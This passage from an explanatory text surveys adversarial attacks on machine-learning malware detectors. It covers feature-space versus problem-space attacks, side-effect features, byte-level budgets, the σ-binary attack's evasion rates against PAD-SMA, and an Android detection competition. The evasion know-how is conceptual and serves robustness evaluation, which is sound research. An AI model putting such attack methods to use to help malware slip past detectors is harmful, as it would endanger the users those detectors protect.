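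### When no object matches the vector

Turning feature values back into a real object is much harder for programs than for traffic, whose features at least have known formulas. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes feature extraction as a function φ that turns an object z into a vector x = φ(z). An attack in feature space returns x + δ, but φ usually has no inverse. There may be no program with exactly those features, and if there is one, it may not do what the attacker needs.

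Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint on a real attack. The attacker must be able to carry out the changes, the object must keep its function, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive any cleaning before classification. Meeting these constraints often changes other features too. Adding one component to a program, for example, may require adding others it depends on. The paper calls these extra changes side-effect features and writes them as η, so the classifier receives x + δ + η.

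Because the side effects η follow no particular direction, they can help or harm the attack. This matters most for attacks such as HopSkipJump that stop just past the decision boundary, since a small side effect could restore the correct label. PGD can keep raising the loss after it succeeds, so its examples can withstand larger side effects.

Two theorems relate feature-space attacks to attacks with real objects. A real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under constraints that every real object satisfies. The converse also requires that the attacker can produce every allowed feature change exactly, which is nearly true for images but rarely true for software.

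An exact search that finds no evasion therefore also rules out real attacks, if its box contains everything a real attacker can produce. Zaro's box may not, because a sender who transmits more packets will probably get more replies, which changes features that the search holds fixed. A successful feature-space attack proves even less about real traffic, because the altered flow may be impossible.

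Pierazzi and colleagues also built an attack on real Android apps, which took minutes per app and evaded both a well-known detector and its hardened version. However, *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) found that existing attacks on real apps remain largely impractical, because many cause numerous side effects or produce apps that fail to build. Counting failed builds as detections would overestimate robustness, as would using a weak search in feature space.

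### Budgets for files

The size of a change may also be the wrong thing to limit. Changes to a photograph have to be small so that a person looking at it won't notice them, but nobody looks at the bytes of a program. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) therefore limits the kinds of change an attacker can make, but not the number.

Some detectors can have a robustness guarantee that doesn't depend on ε. If attackers can only raise features, and the detector's score never falls when a feature rises, no sequence of changes can make a detected program look harmless. This design loses some detection performance, and the guarantee fails if attackers learn to lower a feature. An ordinary L∞ attack would make such a detector look less robust than it is, because it would lower features freely and report evasions that nobody could carry out.

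Other researchers keep a budget but measure it in changes to the file. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 detectors of Windows malware by plotting detection against the number of bytes inserted or replaced. The attacks preserve the program's function and range in size from a few bytes to megabytes. Detectors with hand-designed features did better on almost all the benchmark's measures than most networks that read raw bytes. These curves have the same form as the feature-space curves, but their horizontal axis measures changes an attacker can actually make.

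### Features that are only 0 or 1

Many malware detectors use binary features that record whether a program contains a certain element. Switching one such feature or all of them is a change of size 1 in L∞, so an L∞ curve is nearly useless. If the evaluator rounds altered values at 0.5, FGSM has no effect at budgets below 0.5. Above that, it can switch every feature whose gradient points towards the other value, all at once. For a useful curve, the budget should be the number of switched features (the L0 norm).

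Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, show how much the rounding method affects an attack's success. An L2 attack may change many features by only, say, 0.3 each, and rounding at 0.5 then erases every change. They ran the Carlini & Wagner L2 attack with different rounding methods. Against an undefended network, it succeeded on 100% of samples with their own method and on 49% with the better of two common ones. Against PAD-SMA, the most robust defence they tested, the rates were 37% and 8%.

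They then designed an attack for binary features, called σ-binary. PAD-SMA had previously kept more than 83% accuracy against 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on the number of changes. These are the new attack's success rates:

| Features changed | Fewer than 10 | Up to 50 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success against PAD-SMA | 36% | 90% | 95% |

Four defences that add a separate detector for adversarial inputs did much worse, and σ-binary reached 100% success against all of them within 20 changes. As with the audited image defences, earlier attacks had failed for reasons that had little to do with robustness. But σ-binary works in feature space, so its success rates don't show how many working apps would evade these detectors.

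### A contest with separate scores

The European research network ELSA organised the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition at a 2025 conference on trustworthy machine learning, and the competition scored the two kinds of attack separately. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe its rules in *DeepTrust*, a paper about the winning entry. Detectors were trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested on apps from 2020 to 2022. To qualify for either attack track, a detector had to flag no more than 1% of harmless apps.

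| | Feature-space track | Problem-space track |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack changes | A vector of about 1.46 million binary features | The app itself, with its function preserved |
| What the attacker knows | The features and the model's confidence scores | Neither the model nor its features |
| Budget | 25, 50 and 100 features | 100 features |
| Ranking | Detection at 100 changes | Detection at 100 changes |

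(A third track measured how detectors age as apps change over time.)

Separate scores keep a detector's feature-space result from being mistaken for evidence about real apps. But the difference between the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the attacker in the problem-space track also knows less. To measure that effect, the organisers would have to give both attackers the same information.

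DeepTrust won with a sequence of neural networks in which an input's scores determine which network produces the final output. Its detection rate was up to 266% higher than the runner-up's under feature-space attack and up to 217% higher under problem-space attack. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute this partly to the attacker not knowing which network produced the output. This calls for caution about the result, because hiding information can make a standard search fail even when changes that evade detection still exist. An adaptive attack that targets all the networks at once would be a stronger test.
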